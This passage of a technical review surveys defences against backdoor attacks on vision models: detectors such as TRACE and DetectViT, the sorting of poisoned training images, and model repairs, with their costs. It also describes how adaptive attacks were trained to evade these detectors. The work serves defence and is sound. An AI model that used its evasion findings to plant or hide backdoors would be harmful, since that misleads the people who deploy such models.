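An overlay is not enough to hide the patch, as the filter from the earlier noise example shows. The patch adds 1,275 to the filter's output, and averaging the picture with another halves this to about 638. If the other picture has a uniform brightness of 100 at that spot, it adds only 0.5 × (500 − 400) = 50, because the filter's five positive and four negative weights almost cancel out. The filter therefore still responds strongly to the patch. A flip moves the patch 29 columns away, so a backdoor that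 depends on position no longer responds.

The contrast suggests combining the two tests and flagging only pictures whose label survives overlays but not a flip. Suppose Flip wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures and STRIP wrongly flags 1%. If these errors were independent, both tests would flag only 0.05% of clean pictures. With one triggered picture in a thousand, about two thirds of flagged pictures would then carry a trigger, compared with 2% for Flip alone. The true share could be higher, since a clean picture that keeps its label under heavy overlays is probably an easy one that also survives a flip. This is only a calculation, and it assumes a fixed trigger without mirror symmetry. If an attacker trained the backdoor to tolerate movement, triggered pictures would keep their label after a flip and escape the combined test, although STRIP alone might still catch them.

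### TRACE: both signs in object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and gives each box a class and a confidence. A trigger can make the detector report an object that isn't there or overlook one that is. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the first kind of trigger is too stable and the second makes the picture too unstable. Its method, TRACE, tests for both.

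The first test changes the background. Detectors often rely on an object's surroundings. In one example, the detection of a banana depended heavily on the green plants around it, and blending in a picture of a fire lowered the confidence. A trigger that the model reports as a person doesn't depend on its surroundings in this way. The second test adds a familiar object and checks whether the detector can find it everywhere. The steps are:

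1. Blend 30 different backgrounds faintly into the picture, and calculate how much the confidence of each detected object varies.
2. Set aside objects that closely resemble a reference picture of their class. Stop signs, for example, look so uniform that detectors recognise them almost anywhere. Keep the lowest variance among the remaining objects.
3. Paste copies of a stop sign at random places in the original picture, and repeat this 50 times. Measure how much the sign's confidence varies with its position and whether new objects appear.
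4. Combine the two variances into a score, and flag the picture if it exceeds a threshold.

The third step exposes triggers that make objects vanish from the detector's output. Such a trigger also suppresses detection of other objects near it, so the detector's confidence in the stop sign drops sharply as the sign approaches the trigger. When the sign covers the trigger completely, the detector finds the sign again, and the missing objects can reappear.

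The score is σ(V₂) − σ(V₁), where V₁ is the variance from the background test, V₂ is the variance from the stop-sign test, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The score rises as V₁ falls or V₂ rises. With a threshold of zero, TRACE flags a picture if V₂ is larger than V₁.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks with three object detectors and three datasets. They count 42 backdoored models in their results section but 63 in their conclusion. On MS-COCO, a large collection of pictures of everyday scenes, TRACE had an average AUROC of 0.90 with the detector YOLOv5, while versions of TeCo, STRIP and SCALE-UP adapted to object detection averaged 0.58, 0.54 and 0.47. With the other two detectors, TRACE scored 0.85 and 0.82 on the same pictures.

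They attribute the older methods' failure partly to changing every pixel in the same way. In a scene with many small objects, most pixels belong to the background, and a uniform change doesn't separate the background's influence from the object's. TRACE needs a public collection of backgrounds and reference pictures, but no training data or access to the model's weights.

They also trained attacks with a penalty for being detectable by TRACE. The strongest penalty cut TRACE's AUROC to about 0.6 for all three attacks tested, but the ASR fell to between 58% and 73%. With a weaker penalty, the ASR stayed at 89% or more, but TRACE's AUROC was still at least 0.85.

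### DetectViT: reading attention instead of changing the picture

All of these detectors run the model on altered pictures and infer from its predictions what it relied on. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed reading this directly from inside a vision transformer, running the model only on the original picture.

Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which set how much weight each tile of the picture gets when the layer updates a summary of the whole. On clean pictures, different heads tend to concentrate on different tiles. Huang and colleagues found that a conspicuous patch makes nearly all of them concentrate on the same place. When a faint trigger is spread over the whole picture, some heads concentrate on a few tiles and others spread their attention widely.

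DetectViT calculates one score for each pattern. The first is the average cosine similarity between the heads' attention weights in a layer. The similarity is 1 for two heads that attend only to the same tile and 0 for two that attend to entirely different tiles. The second score is the variance across heads in the entropy of their attention weights. A head's entropy is low when its attention is concentrated and high when it is spread out. For each score, DetectViT uses the highest value from any layer.

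The defender sets the thresholds by running the model on 64 to 128 pictures presumed clean, which can come from an unrelated dataset. Each threshold is the mean score plus three standard deviations. DetectViT flags a picture if either score exceeds its threshold.

Huang and colleagues compared it with TeCo, SCALE-UP and PatchProc, a detector for vision transformers that alters tiles and checks whether the label changes. BadViT and BadCLIP each use one optimised patch in a fixed place, while TrojViT places several patches to suit each picture. Each cell below gives the share of triggered pictures caught, the share of clean pictures flagged, and the AUROC.

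| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0% / 61.9% / 0.63 | 55.0% / 51.8% / 0.51 | 99.2% / 39.5% / 0.89 | 66.8% / 57.0% / 0.57 |
| SCALE-UP | 88.7% / 30.7% / 0.81 | 85.0% / 42.0% / 0.74 | 91.8% / 65.0% / 0.66 | 84.0% / 13.1% / 0.88 |
| PatchProc | 90.6% / 18.4% / 0.89 | 87.6% / 21.4% / 0.85 | 87.0% / 26.8% / 0.82 | 0.0% / 20.2% / 0.47 |
| DetectViT | 100% / 1.6% / 1.00 | 90.8% / 5.9% / 0.95 | 100% / 0.2% / 1.00 | 94.0% / 6.5% / 0.97 |

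DetectViT also caught 96% of triggered pictures in an attack on LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. The three detectors that compare labels don't work here, because a free-form description has no label to compare.

These tests are weaker evidence of how well TeCo works in general. Liu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.985 for TeCo on a different, larger vision transformer. The three attacks made for transformers use optimised triggers, which damage may affect quite differently from an arbitrary black and white patch. The results also don't extend to convolutional networks, which have no attention heads of this kind.

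DetectViT's low false-alarm rates depend on which pictures set the thresholds. When 128 photographs of plants and animals set them, DetectViT flagged 0.17% of clean pictures in the BadCLIP test. If one picture in a thousand were triggered, 37% of flagged pictures would carry a trigger, far more than for the other detectors in the table. With 128 photographs of food, DetectViT flagged 8.5% of clean pictures, so only about 1% of flagged pictures would carry a trigger, with one picture in a thousand triggered as before. For TrojViT, the false-alarm rate with 64 photographs of food was 20.3%.

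The defender also needs access to the attention weights, which online services don't normally provide. For someone who runs the model, using these weights adds very little computation, since the model calculates them anyway.

When Huang and colleagues trained attacks to hide from both scores by penalising those scores, the ASR of BadCLIP fell from nearly 100% to 14.9%. BadViT kept an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 40.7%, and DetectViT still caught every triggered image. The penalty didn't change any of TrojViT's results, because that attack alters only the final classification step and not the layers that produce the attention weights. Huang and colleagues tried only one way of hiding, which isn't enough to support their conclusion that no attack can avoid leaving these signs without destroying itself.

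## Finding poisoned training images by their sensitivity

A defender who controls the training can look for poisoned images in a suspect dataset before training the final model. In *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (2022), Chen, Wu and Wang proposed ranking the training images by how much a network's internal features change when the image is transformed. They call this measure feature consistency towards transformations (FCT), although a high value means low consistency.

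A defender searching for poisoned training images can use much harsher transformations than one who flips or shrinks inputs while the classifier is in use, because the classifier doesn't have to label the altered images correctly. The standard choice is to rotate each image by a random angle of up to 180 degrees, then shift it horizontally and vertically.

### Scoring and ranking the images

The method has four steps:

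1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset for two passes, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Train it for a few more passes to push the average features of different classes apart.
3. Run every training picture through the network in its original and its transformed version, and calculate the score.
4. Sort the pictures by score. Label the lowest 20% clean and the highest 5% poisoned, and leave the other 75% undecided.

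The score of a picture x is

Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖²

where T is the transformation and f(x) is the list of numbers that the network calculates just before its final layer (512 of them in ResNet-18). Suppose there were only two. A ship with the trigger and the label "deer" might have the features (1, 9), close to those of real deer. Rotation breaks the trigger's alignment, and the features become (7, 2), close to those of other ships. The score is 6² + 7² = 85. A clean ship might move from (8, 1) to (6, 2), which gives a score of 5.

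The second step is meant for label-consistent attacks. A poisoned picture of a deer still shows a deer after it loses its trigger, so its features change little, and after two passes its score was no higher than a clean picture's. The extra training lowers the average cosine similarity between the centres of the classes. In one test, it raised the distance between the poisoned and clean pictures of the target class from 0.25 to 4.96, and the scores then separated the two groups. Chen, Wu and Wang don't explain why this works, and the reason isn't obvious, since the two groups share a label and the extra training only pushes different labels apart.

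### Why the first training is short and plain

After two passes, the network gives more than 90% of the poisoned training images the target label. Stopping there probably also keeps the scores of clean pictures low. The network may still rely on crude features such as overall colour, which hardly change when a picture is turned upside down, whereas a fully trained network might react strongly to an inverted truck if its training images showed only upright ones. This is conjecture, because Chen, Wu and Wang report no comparison with longer training. Stopping too early is risky, since a network that hasn't learned the trigger shouldn't react when the trigger moves.

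They also leave out all data augmentation at this stage, arguing that it would hinder the backdoor. Rotating and shifting the images during training would especially harm the score, because the network would either fail to learn the trigger or learn to tolerate its movement. In both cases, a poisoned image's features would change less when the defender transformed it. The final model can still train with augmentation, because the scores come from a separate network.

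The exact choice of transformation matters less. Chen, Wu and Wang tried all 36 ordered pairs of six operations (rotating, shifting, flipping, cropping, blurring and erasing a random rectangle) on the BadNets and Blended attacks. With most pairs, nearly 100% of the images placed in the "clean" and "poisoned" groups belonged there. Flipping twice failed because the second flip undoes the first.

### From a ranking to a clean model

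The two labelled groups can be used in either of two ways. The first is to train a new model from scratch with a method called D-ST (distinguishment and secure training), which trains the layers that produce the features separately from the final classifier.

For undecided and suspect pictures, the feature training ignores the labels and teaches the network only to give two altered versions of the same picture similar features, so it never pairs the trigger with its target label. For pictures in the clean group, the training also teaches the network to give different pictures of the same class similar features. The classifier then learns from the clean group, with a small penalty for giving suspect pictures their listed labels.

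The feature training needs to use some labels but not all. When it used every label, SIG, a label-consistent attack that adds faint stripes to images, had an attack success rate of 99.8%. When it used none, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 83% and 86%.

The second method, D-BR (distinguishment and backdoor removal), starts with a backdoored model trained normally on all the data. For 20 rounds, it alternates between one pass over the suspect group that makes the listed labels less likely (unlearning) and one pass over the clean group that makes the labels more likely (relearning). Unlearning alone removed the backdoor but steadily reduced clean accuracy, while relearning alone barely lowered the ASR.

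The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The attacker poisoned 10% of the images outside the target class, except in the two label-consistent attacks, where the attacker poisoned 10% of the images in the target class. The Trojan attack calculates its patch from a trained network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, as percentages.

| Attack | No defence | D-ST | D-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
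| BadNets, one target label | 91.6 / 100 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.4 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 92.8 / 88.0 | 89.2 / 2.1 | 92.6 / 0.6 |
| Trojan | 91.9 / 100 | 93.7 / 0.0 | 92.2 / 0.8 |
| Blended, striped pattern | 92.1 / 100 | 93.6 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 0.1 |
| Blended, Hello Kitty | 92.7 / 100 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 92.1 / 0.1 |
| SIG | 92.9 / 99.7 | 90.1 / 0.0 | 92.7 / 0.2 |
| Label-consistent | 93.2 / 93.3 | 90.5 / 6.4 | 92.1 / 0.0 |

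D-BR reduced accuracy very little on average. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it cut the average attack success rate of four attacks from 98.2% to 0.02%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 83.0%. Attacks with triggers that cover the whole image did no better than those with corner patches, since a large rotation misaligns both kinds of trigger.

### How much of the credit belongs to the score

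A low final ASR does not prove that the score identified the poisoned images. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, 4,500 of the 50,000 training images (9%) carry the trigger. When Chen, Wu and Wang replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, exactly 9% of the 2,500 images flagged as poisoned actually were, the same share expected from a random selection. D-BR still cut the ASR to zero, and clean accuracy fell by only 2.4 points.

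The ranking still worked at its other end, where the share of poisoned pictures in the "clean" group rounded to zero. A random choice of 10,000 pictures would have contained about 900 poisoned ones, and relearning on such a set would probably have restored the backdoor. Chen, Wu and Wang also ran D-BR with three other scores in place of their own, and with two of them the ASR stayed above the clean accuracy for BadNets, Blended and the label-consistent attack. So the score does matter, but perhaps more for finding pictures that are safe to learn from than for finding poisoned ones. Chen, Wu and Wang suspect that squared distance works less well with longer lists of features, and ResNet-50 has 2,048.

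The fixed cut-offs also cause errors. The defender always labels 5% of the images as poisoned, regardless of how many actually are. The SIG test had 500 poisoned images, so at least 2,000 of the 2,500 suspects were clean. With only 75 poisoned images, which can be enough for BadNets, at least 97% of the suspects would be clean. Results were already somewhat weaker when the attacker poisoned 5% of the images instead of 10%. At 5%, D-BR left an ASR of 4.2% against BadNets, and D-ST left 9.4%. Chen, Wu and Wang did not test lower rates.

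### Attacks with many target labels or none

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods for cleaning datasets tend to wrongly assume that a trigger is easier to learn than a real object. This assumption holds for most attacks with one target label, but not for all-to-all attacks, where the label also depends on the object. It also fails for untargeted attacks, in which every poisoned image gets a random label and the attacker only wants the model to be wrong.

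Hou and colleagues tested whether poisoned images still respond differently to perturbation by multiplying the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, as SCALE-UP does, and separately altering the network's weights. They measured how far the model's confidence in its original label fell. For BadNets with one target label, confidence changed very differently for clean and poisoned images, but for the all-to-all and untargeted versions it fell in much the same way for both.

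SCALE-UP therefore found every poisoned image in the first case but few in the other two. In the all-to-all case, it found 20.4% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 19.9% of clean ones, no better than chance. In the untargeted case, it found 7.6% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 23.0% of clean ones.

None of these tests rotated, shifted or flipped images, and none included FCT. There is reason to expect FCT to give a different result. SCALE-UP works only if the trigger overpowers the object, which can't happen if the label depends on both, whereas FCT requires only that the features change when the trigger stops working. If a ship is labeled "truck" with the trigger and "ship" without it, the features must have changed, because the final layer computes the label from the features alone.

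The all-to-all results in the table support this only indirectly, because they show the ASR after D-ST and D-BR, not how many poisoned images the score found.

Another experiment by Hou and colleagues is more troubling for FCT. They tracked the ASR of BadNets and WaNet through the first ten passes of training. With one target label, it quickly approached 100%. In the all-to-all attacks it lagged behind clean accuracy, and in the untargeted attacks it stayed near zero. A network trained for two passes would then have learned little or nothing about an untargeted trigger, so moving the trigger should leave the features unchanged. Training for longer might help, but it could also make clean images more sensitive. Chen, Wu and Wang did not test untargeted attacks, so the objection may well hold for those attacks because of when the network learns the trigger.

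### Later tests and other signals

D-BR performed poorly in an outside test. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and used one configuration of D-BR against five attacks. The average ASR fell only from 88.4% to 41.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 40.1%. Against Blended with a Hello Kitty picture, the ASR was still 98.5%. Against PhysicalBA, it dropped to 5.7%, but the model classified only 30.6% of clean pictures correctly, which is too few for it to be useful.

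Pu and colleagues say that published results differ because researchers tune defences to each attack, which a real defender can't do. Such tuning doesn't explain this gap, since Chen, Wu and Wang also used the same cut-offs and transformations throughout. At their own 5% poisoning rate, they measured an average ASR of 2.1% and a clean accuracy of 89.1% across four attacks.

The removal step is a more likely cause. Pu and colleagues describe five passes of unlearning but don't mention relearning, and unlearning alone is known to damage accuracy. The SIG tests also differ in strength, because 5% of the whole dataset is ten times as many images as 5% of the target class. The retest therefore shows that D-BR is easy to get wrong, but gives little evidence about the score itself.

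Pu and colleagues' own method relies on the opposite signal. They paste a small patch, calculated to disturb the network, at a random place in each image, and find that the network's predictions are more stable on poisoned images than on clean ones. The two findings are compatible because a patch that misses the trigger leaves the trigger in its original position.

Other detectors look for poisoned images without spatially transforming them. *Don't FREAK Out* (Al Kader Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) uses differences in the network's sensitivity to image frequencies, roughly the coarse and fine detail in a picture. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the directions in which the network's internal signals for each image would have to change to raise the score of the image's label. In the target class,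 these directions differ clearly between clean and poisoned images.

Hou and colleagues' method, FLARE, collects extreme values from every layer, groups the images by these values and treats the more tightly packed group as poisoned. With 10% of the data poisoned, it found at least 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, including six of the seven untargeted ones.

FLARE did much worse in a comparison by Yang, Huang and colleagues (*SCR*, November 2026), where attackers poisoned at most 5% of the data and often 1%. On average, it found 41% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 53% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on Tiny ImageNet. Yuan and colleagues' method found 71%, 43% and 64%. The low poisoning rate can't be the only reason FLARE did worse, because at a 1% rate it found just 7% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10 but all of them on Tiny ImageNet.

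Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR, found more than 99.5% of the poisoned pictures in each dataset and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the clean ones. It needs 30 trusted pictures per class. For each training picture, it finds the mixture of trusted pictures from the same class that best reproduces the picture's features, then subtracts that mixture. If the remainders in one class share an unusually strong common direction, SCR flags the pictures whose remainders point that way.

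This only works if one class stands out, so an all-to-all attack, which poisons every class, would probably go undetected. Yang and colleagues leave multiple targets to future work. None of the comparisons by Yang, Hou, Yuan and their respective colleagues includes FCT, so they don't show how it would rank.

False alarms matter less here than in detectors that screen the pictures a deployed model receives. If 1% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned and SCR wrongly flags 2% of the clean pictures, about two thirds of the flagged pictures are clean, but the defender loses only about 1,000 of 50,000 training pictures. Yang and colleagues removed everything SCR had flagged and retrained. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was then 0.5% and clean accuracy averaged 94.6%, compared with 95.0% for a model trained on the original clean dataset.

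## Computational cost compared with repairing the model

A defender who has a finished model but not its training data can't look for poisoned images and retrain. They can repair the model or train a second network to clean its inputs, but both take computing time before the model is ready for use. Flip and ShrinkPad need no such preparation. To measure the time saved, Li and colleagues timed three retraining-based defences on their backdoored CIFAR-10 models, using a single GeForce GTX 1080, a 2016 graphics card.

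### Three older defences

Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that the backdoor sits in parts of the network that are barely active on clean pictures. The defender runs clean pictures through the model, measures the average output of each channel in the last convolutional layers, and removes the least active channels. After each round of removals, the defender has to run the pictures again to check the accuracy. The full method ends with fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on clean pictures that recovers some of the lost accuracy, but Li and colleagues left this step out.

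Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that make the model label every clean picture as t while covering as little of the picture as possible. It minimises

L( f((1 − m)x + m·p), t ) + λ Σ |m|

averaged over clean pictures x. The first term is large when the model doesn't answer t, the second is large when the mask is, and λ sets the balance between them. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, Neural Cleanse takes that class as the target label and the mask and pattern as the trigger. The defender can then train the model to ignore them.

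Each search resembles a training run, with many forward and backward passes through the network, and a ten-class model needs ten searches. Li and colleagues measured about 30,000 seconds for VGG-19 and 80,000 for ResNet-34, or 3,000 to 8,000 seconds per class. At that rate, the searches for a 1,000-class model would take 35 to 93 days.

An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. The defender trains one on clean pictures and places it in front of the classifier. Because the autoencoder has never learned to rebuild the trigger, it tends to leave the trigger out. Training the autoencoder takes time but doesn't change the classifier, so one autoencoder can serve several models that handle the same kind of picture.

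The table sets the preparation times beside the results, which are averages over three attacks (BadNets, Blended and label-consistent) and two networks.

| Defence | Preparation, VGG-19 | Preparation, ResNet-34 | Clean accuracy | ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 92.5% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 400 s | 600 s | 87.3% | 3.4% | 18.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30,000 s | 80,000 s | 89.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
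| Autoencoder | 2,000 s | 2,000 s | 86.8% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Flip | 0 | 0 | 91.9% | 33.0% | 98.8% |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 0 | 0 | 89.2% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The first version of the preprint reports about 2 seconds for the autoencoder, and the later version reports about 2,000 seconds. The later figure is far more plausible, because two seconds is too short to train such a network on this card.

ShrinkPad-4 did about as well as Neural Cleanse on clean accuracy and nearly as well on ASR, without the 8 to 22 hours of preparation that Neural Cleanse needs. Flip kept the most accuracy, and its poor average ASR comes entirely from the label-consistent attack, because flipping doesn't move that attack's symmetrical trigger. Fine-pruning was erratic. Against the label-consistent attack, it cut the clean accuracy of VGG-19 from 91.3% to 72.6% and left an ASR of 18.9% on ResNet-34. It was run without its fine-tuning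 step, which would probably have recovered some of the accuracy but would have added to the 400 to 600 seconds that fine-pruning took.

### A trigger that defeated the repairs

Li and colleagues tested the same defences against a harder trigger, a universal adversarial perturbation. This is a single set of small pixel changes, calculated from a clean model, that pushes almost any image towards a wrong label. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, as percentages.

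| Defence | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 / 100 | 93.9 / 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 46.9 / 0.0 | 87.8 / 1.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 48.0 / 100 | 73.3 / 100 |
| Autoencoder | 84.0 / 11.6 | 85.9 / 4.5 |
| Flip | 88.9 / 3.6 | 93.6 / 0.7 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 85.0 / 12.4 | 91.5 / 6.2 |

Neural Cleanse needed the most computation of the defences and gave the worst result, leaving the backdoor fully working and damaging the model. Li and colleagues suggest that it failed to reconstruct the trigger because noise is much harder to recover than a compact square. Its bias towards small masks probably contributed. Training a model to ignore the wrong pattern lowers its accuracy and leaves the real trigger working.

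Fine-pruning removed the backdoor, but it ruined VGG-19. Li and colleagues explain that the perturbation depends on all the neurons, including those the model needs for ordinary pictures, so the defender can't prune the backdoor alone. They count fine-pruning as a failure in this test, which seems harsh for ResNet-34, where it did slightly better than the autoencoder on both measures.

They also conclude that their method beats the autoencoder on both accuracy and ASR, which is true of Flip. ShrinkPad-4 kept more accuracy than the autoencoder but left a slightly higher ASR on both networks.

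### Work on every picture

Flip and ShrinkPad have zero cost only in preparation. Like any defence that works on the input, they add some computation to every query, whereas a repaired model runs at the same speed as before, or slightly faster if the repair removed channels.

ShrinkPad adds very little computing time. Ahlers and colleagues timed it on an A100, a data-centre GPU, processing one picture at a time. Each picture took 2.7 to 3.1 milliseconds with an 18-layer network and 4.9 to 5.3 milliseconds with a 34-layer one. Shrinking a picture takes the same time whichever network follows, so the classifier must account for most of the total. If the classifier's running time is proportional to its number of layers, shrinking and padding take only about half a millisecond.

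ZIP, which blurs each picture and rebuilds it with a diffusion model, took 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per picture in the same tests, which is too slow for a car reading road signs. FIRE, the method Ahlers and colleagues propose, took 11.5 to 26.2 milliseconds, after about 0.2 seconds of setup.

FIRE corrects the network's internal signals. It first averages the signals that 100 clean pictures produce at several layers. As pictures suspected of containing the trigger arrive, it estimates the direction in which the trigger shifts the signals, partly by comparing each picture with a blurred and recoloured copy. It then subtracts this shift at one layer, runs the rest of the network, and moves to the next layer if the label hasn't changed. FIRE takes several times as long as ShrinkPad because it has to process the extra copy and run parts of the network repeatedly.

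FIRE took longer, but it classified triggered pictures more accurately once it had seen some of them. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network gave 67.4% of triggered pictures their true label with ShrinkPad and 27.2% with ZIP. With FIRE, the rate was 22.6% for the first triggered picture and 86.2% for the tenth.

FIRE works only on pictures that a detector has flagged, and its timings leave out the detection step. It accepts the first correction that changes the label, so if the detector wrongly flags a clean picture that the model had labelled correctly, any label change FIRE makes is an error.

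Detectors can be much slower than the model they protect. Huang and colleagues timed six of them on vision transformers with an RTX 4090, a fast consumer graphics card, and averaged the times across 100 pictures per model. The six include DeDe and BackdoorIDS, which examine a model's internal features. DeDe tests these features with a separately trained decoder, and BackdoorIDS tracks how they change as it hides more and more of the picture. Times are in milliseconds per picture.

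| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 2,509 | 4,292 | 1,845 | n/a |
| SCALE-UP | 25 | 26 | 70 | n/a |
| PatchProc | 669 | 693 | 826 | n/a |
| DeDe | 21 | 28 | 103 | 606 |
| BackdoorIDS | 173 | 198 | 256 | 3,346 |
| DetectViT | 12 | 13 | 16 | 23 |

DetectViT adds almost no time, because nearly all of its 12 milliseconds is the ordinary run of the model, which has to happen anyway. That figure is therefore a rough estimate of how long one run takes. At that rate, classifying the 75 damaged copies that TeCo makes would take at most 0.9 of its 2.5 seconds on the BadViT model. The rest presumably goes into creating the fog, blur and other damage. SCALE-UP classifies five copies but takes only about twice as long as DetectViT, probably because the GPU processes them together. The table's low figure for DeDe leaves out the time to train its decoder.

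### Preparation and queries in the same total

Chen, Shao and colleagues measured a single overhead for each of three newer defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using an RTX 3090: 36.70 minutes for REFINE, 39.67 for BDMAE and 15.49 for BTI-DBF(P), which reconstructs the trigger and trains a generator to remove it from the input. They call REFINE's overhead comparable to that of the others.

These totals measure different kinds of work. REFINE's 36.70 minutes are for training the network that rewrites the pictures, which the defender does only once. BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder that somebody else has already trained, so its time must go mainly into processing pictures. If the 39.67 minutes cover the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, each one takes 238 milliseconds, and the next 10,000 will take another 39.67 minutes. Once trained, REFINE processes and classifies 10,000 pictures in 6.31 seconds,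 or 0.63 milliseconds each.

BTI-DBF(P) is far faster than Neural Cleanse, but its results depend on how well it reconstructs the trigger. It cut the attack success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 5.6%, but the rate was still 61.5% for Blended and 88.9% for the label-consistent attack.

To compare a single repair with work on every query, divide the time the repair takes, R, by the extra time per query, c:

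N = R / c

A defence that needs no preparation but adds computation to every query eventually uses as much computing time as repairing the model. Fine-pruning took 600 seconds on ResNet-34. If a defender runs the classifier one extra time per picture, for instance to compare the labels before and after a flip, and each extra run takes 0.63 milliseconds, the extra runs add up to 600 seconds after about 950,000 queries (600 / 0.00063). A service would reach that number in 11 days at one query per second, or in just over a day at ten. Neural Cleanse took 80,000 seconds, which the same check would reach only after about 127 million queries.

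The 0.63 milliseconds is itself a rough stand-in, since it includes REFINE's added network and comes from pictures processed in large batches. A picture that arrives alone takes longer. Slower defences reach 600 seconds much sooner:

| Work on each picture | Time | Card | Pictures until 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra run, at REFINE's rate | 0.63 ms | RTX 3090 | 950,000 |
| FIRE, BadNets on CIFAR-10 | 14 ms | A100 | 43,000 |
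| SCALE-UP, BadViT | 25 ms | RTX 4090 | 24,000 |
| BDMAE, if timed on 10,000 pictures | 238 ms | RTX 3090 | 2,500 |
| ZIP, BadNets on CIFAR-10 | 1.4 s | A100 | 430 |
| TeCo, BadViT | 2.5 s | RTX 4090 | 240 |

The hardware, networks and image sizes all differ, so only the orders of magnitude can be compared. The comparison also favours the defences in the table, because fine-pruning took 600 seconds on the oldest card. It would finish sooner on any of the newer cards, which would make every number in the last column smaller.

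For Flip and ShrinkPad, lost accuracy matters far more than lost time. ShrinkPad-4 lowered clean accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points in the tests by Li and colleagues. Over 950,000 clean pictures, that is about 31,000 more wrong answers, compared with ten minutes of computing on one graphics card. Flip would add about 6,000 wrong answers. A detector that keeps the model's original answer avoids these errors, but somebody must deal with its false alarms. If it flags 5% of the 950,000 clean pictures and a person spends five seconds on each, the checking takes 66 hours.

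Repairs lose accuracy too, and permanently, so the comparison depends on how good the repair is.

### Brief fine-tuning on clean pictures

Few people would now be choosing between Flip and running Neural Cleanse for a day. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, including several repairs that need only a few hundred clean pictures. Most of these repairs use 1% of the training set, or 500 pictures for CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning, apparently in its full form here, uses 5%.

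The simplest repair is plain fine-tuning, which trains the model a little longer on clean pictures. FT-SAM fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, it finds a small change to the weights that increases the error, then calculates the correction at that point and applies it to the original weights. This tends to shrink unusually large weights, which often belong to neurons that respond to the trigger. Each step takes about twice as long as a step of plain fine-tuning.

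Two other repairs remove or reset channels. ANP exposes the neurons behind the backdoor by adding the most harmful noise it can find to the weights. CLP needs no images. It uses the weights to calculate how strongly each channel could react to a small change in its input, then removes the channels with extreme values.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. Cells in the middle columns give clean accuracy, then ASR, as percentages. The last column averages the ASR over all 12 attacks.

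| Repair | BadNets | Blended, Hello Kitty | Label-consistent | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 / 100 | 94.4 / 100 | 94.3 / 100 | 98.8 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.4 / 71.7 | 93.1 / 100 | 92.2 / 93.6 | 56.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.1 / 44.0 | 91.6 / 99.6 | 90.3 / 88.5 | 42.7 |
| CLP | 89.0 / 49.0 | 90.3 / 0.5 | 91.0 / 0.4 | 22.7 |
| ANP | 91.6 / 1.1 | 93.6 / 0.3 | 91.0 / 24.4 | 15.8 |
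| FT-SAM | 92.0 / 2.8 | 92.5 / 1.7 | 91.5 / 1.9 | 5.4 |

FT-SAM reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points on average, about half as much as ShrinkPad-4 did in the older tests. It also worked against the label-consistent attack that defeats Flip.

Counting model runs gives an estimate of the computation a repair needs that doesn't depend on the hardware. Training on a picture takes roughly as much computation as classifying it three times, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Fine-tuning on 500 pictures for 100 epochs therefore equals about 150,000 classifications, or 300,000 with FT-SAM. A defender who checks each picture by classifying one flipped copy reaches the FT-SAM total after 300,000 queries, and one who uses TeCo, with its 75 copies, reaches it after 4,000. The number of epochs is only an example, but the repair should take minutes on a current GPU.

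Plain fine-tuning takes just as little computation but is much less reliable. Chen, Shao and colleagues also tried it on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, and the ASR fell only from 100% to 91.7%, whereas it fell to 44.0% in the test by Xu and colleagues. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the settings, and in the DeepSweep tests it also varied with the trigger.

Results for fine-pruning show a similar spread. Li and colleagues reduced the ASR of BadNets to below 1%, while Xu and colleagues still measured 71.7% after fine-pruning. Their settings differed in several ways, but one reason may be that fine-pruning probably removed far fewer channels in the newer tests. It never lowered accuracy by much more than two points in those tests, but sometimes lowered it by nearly 20 in the older ones.

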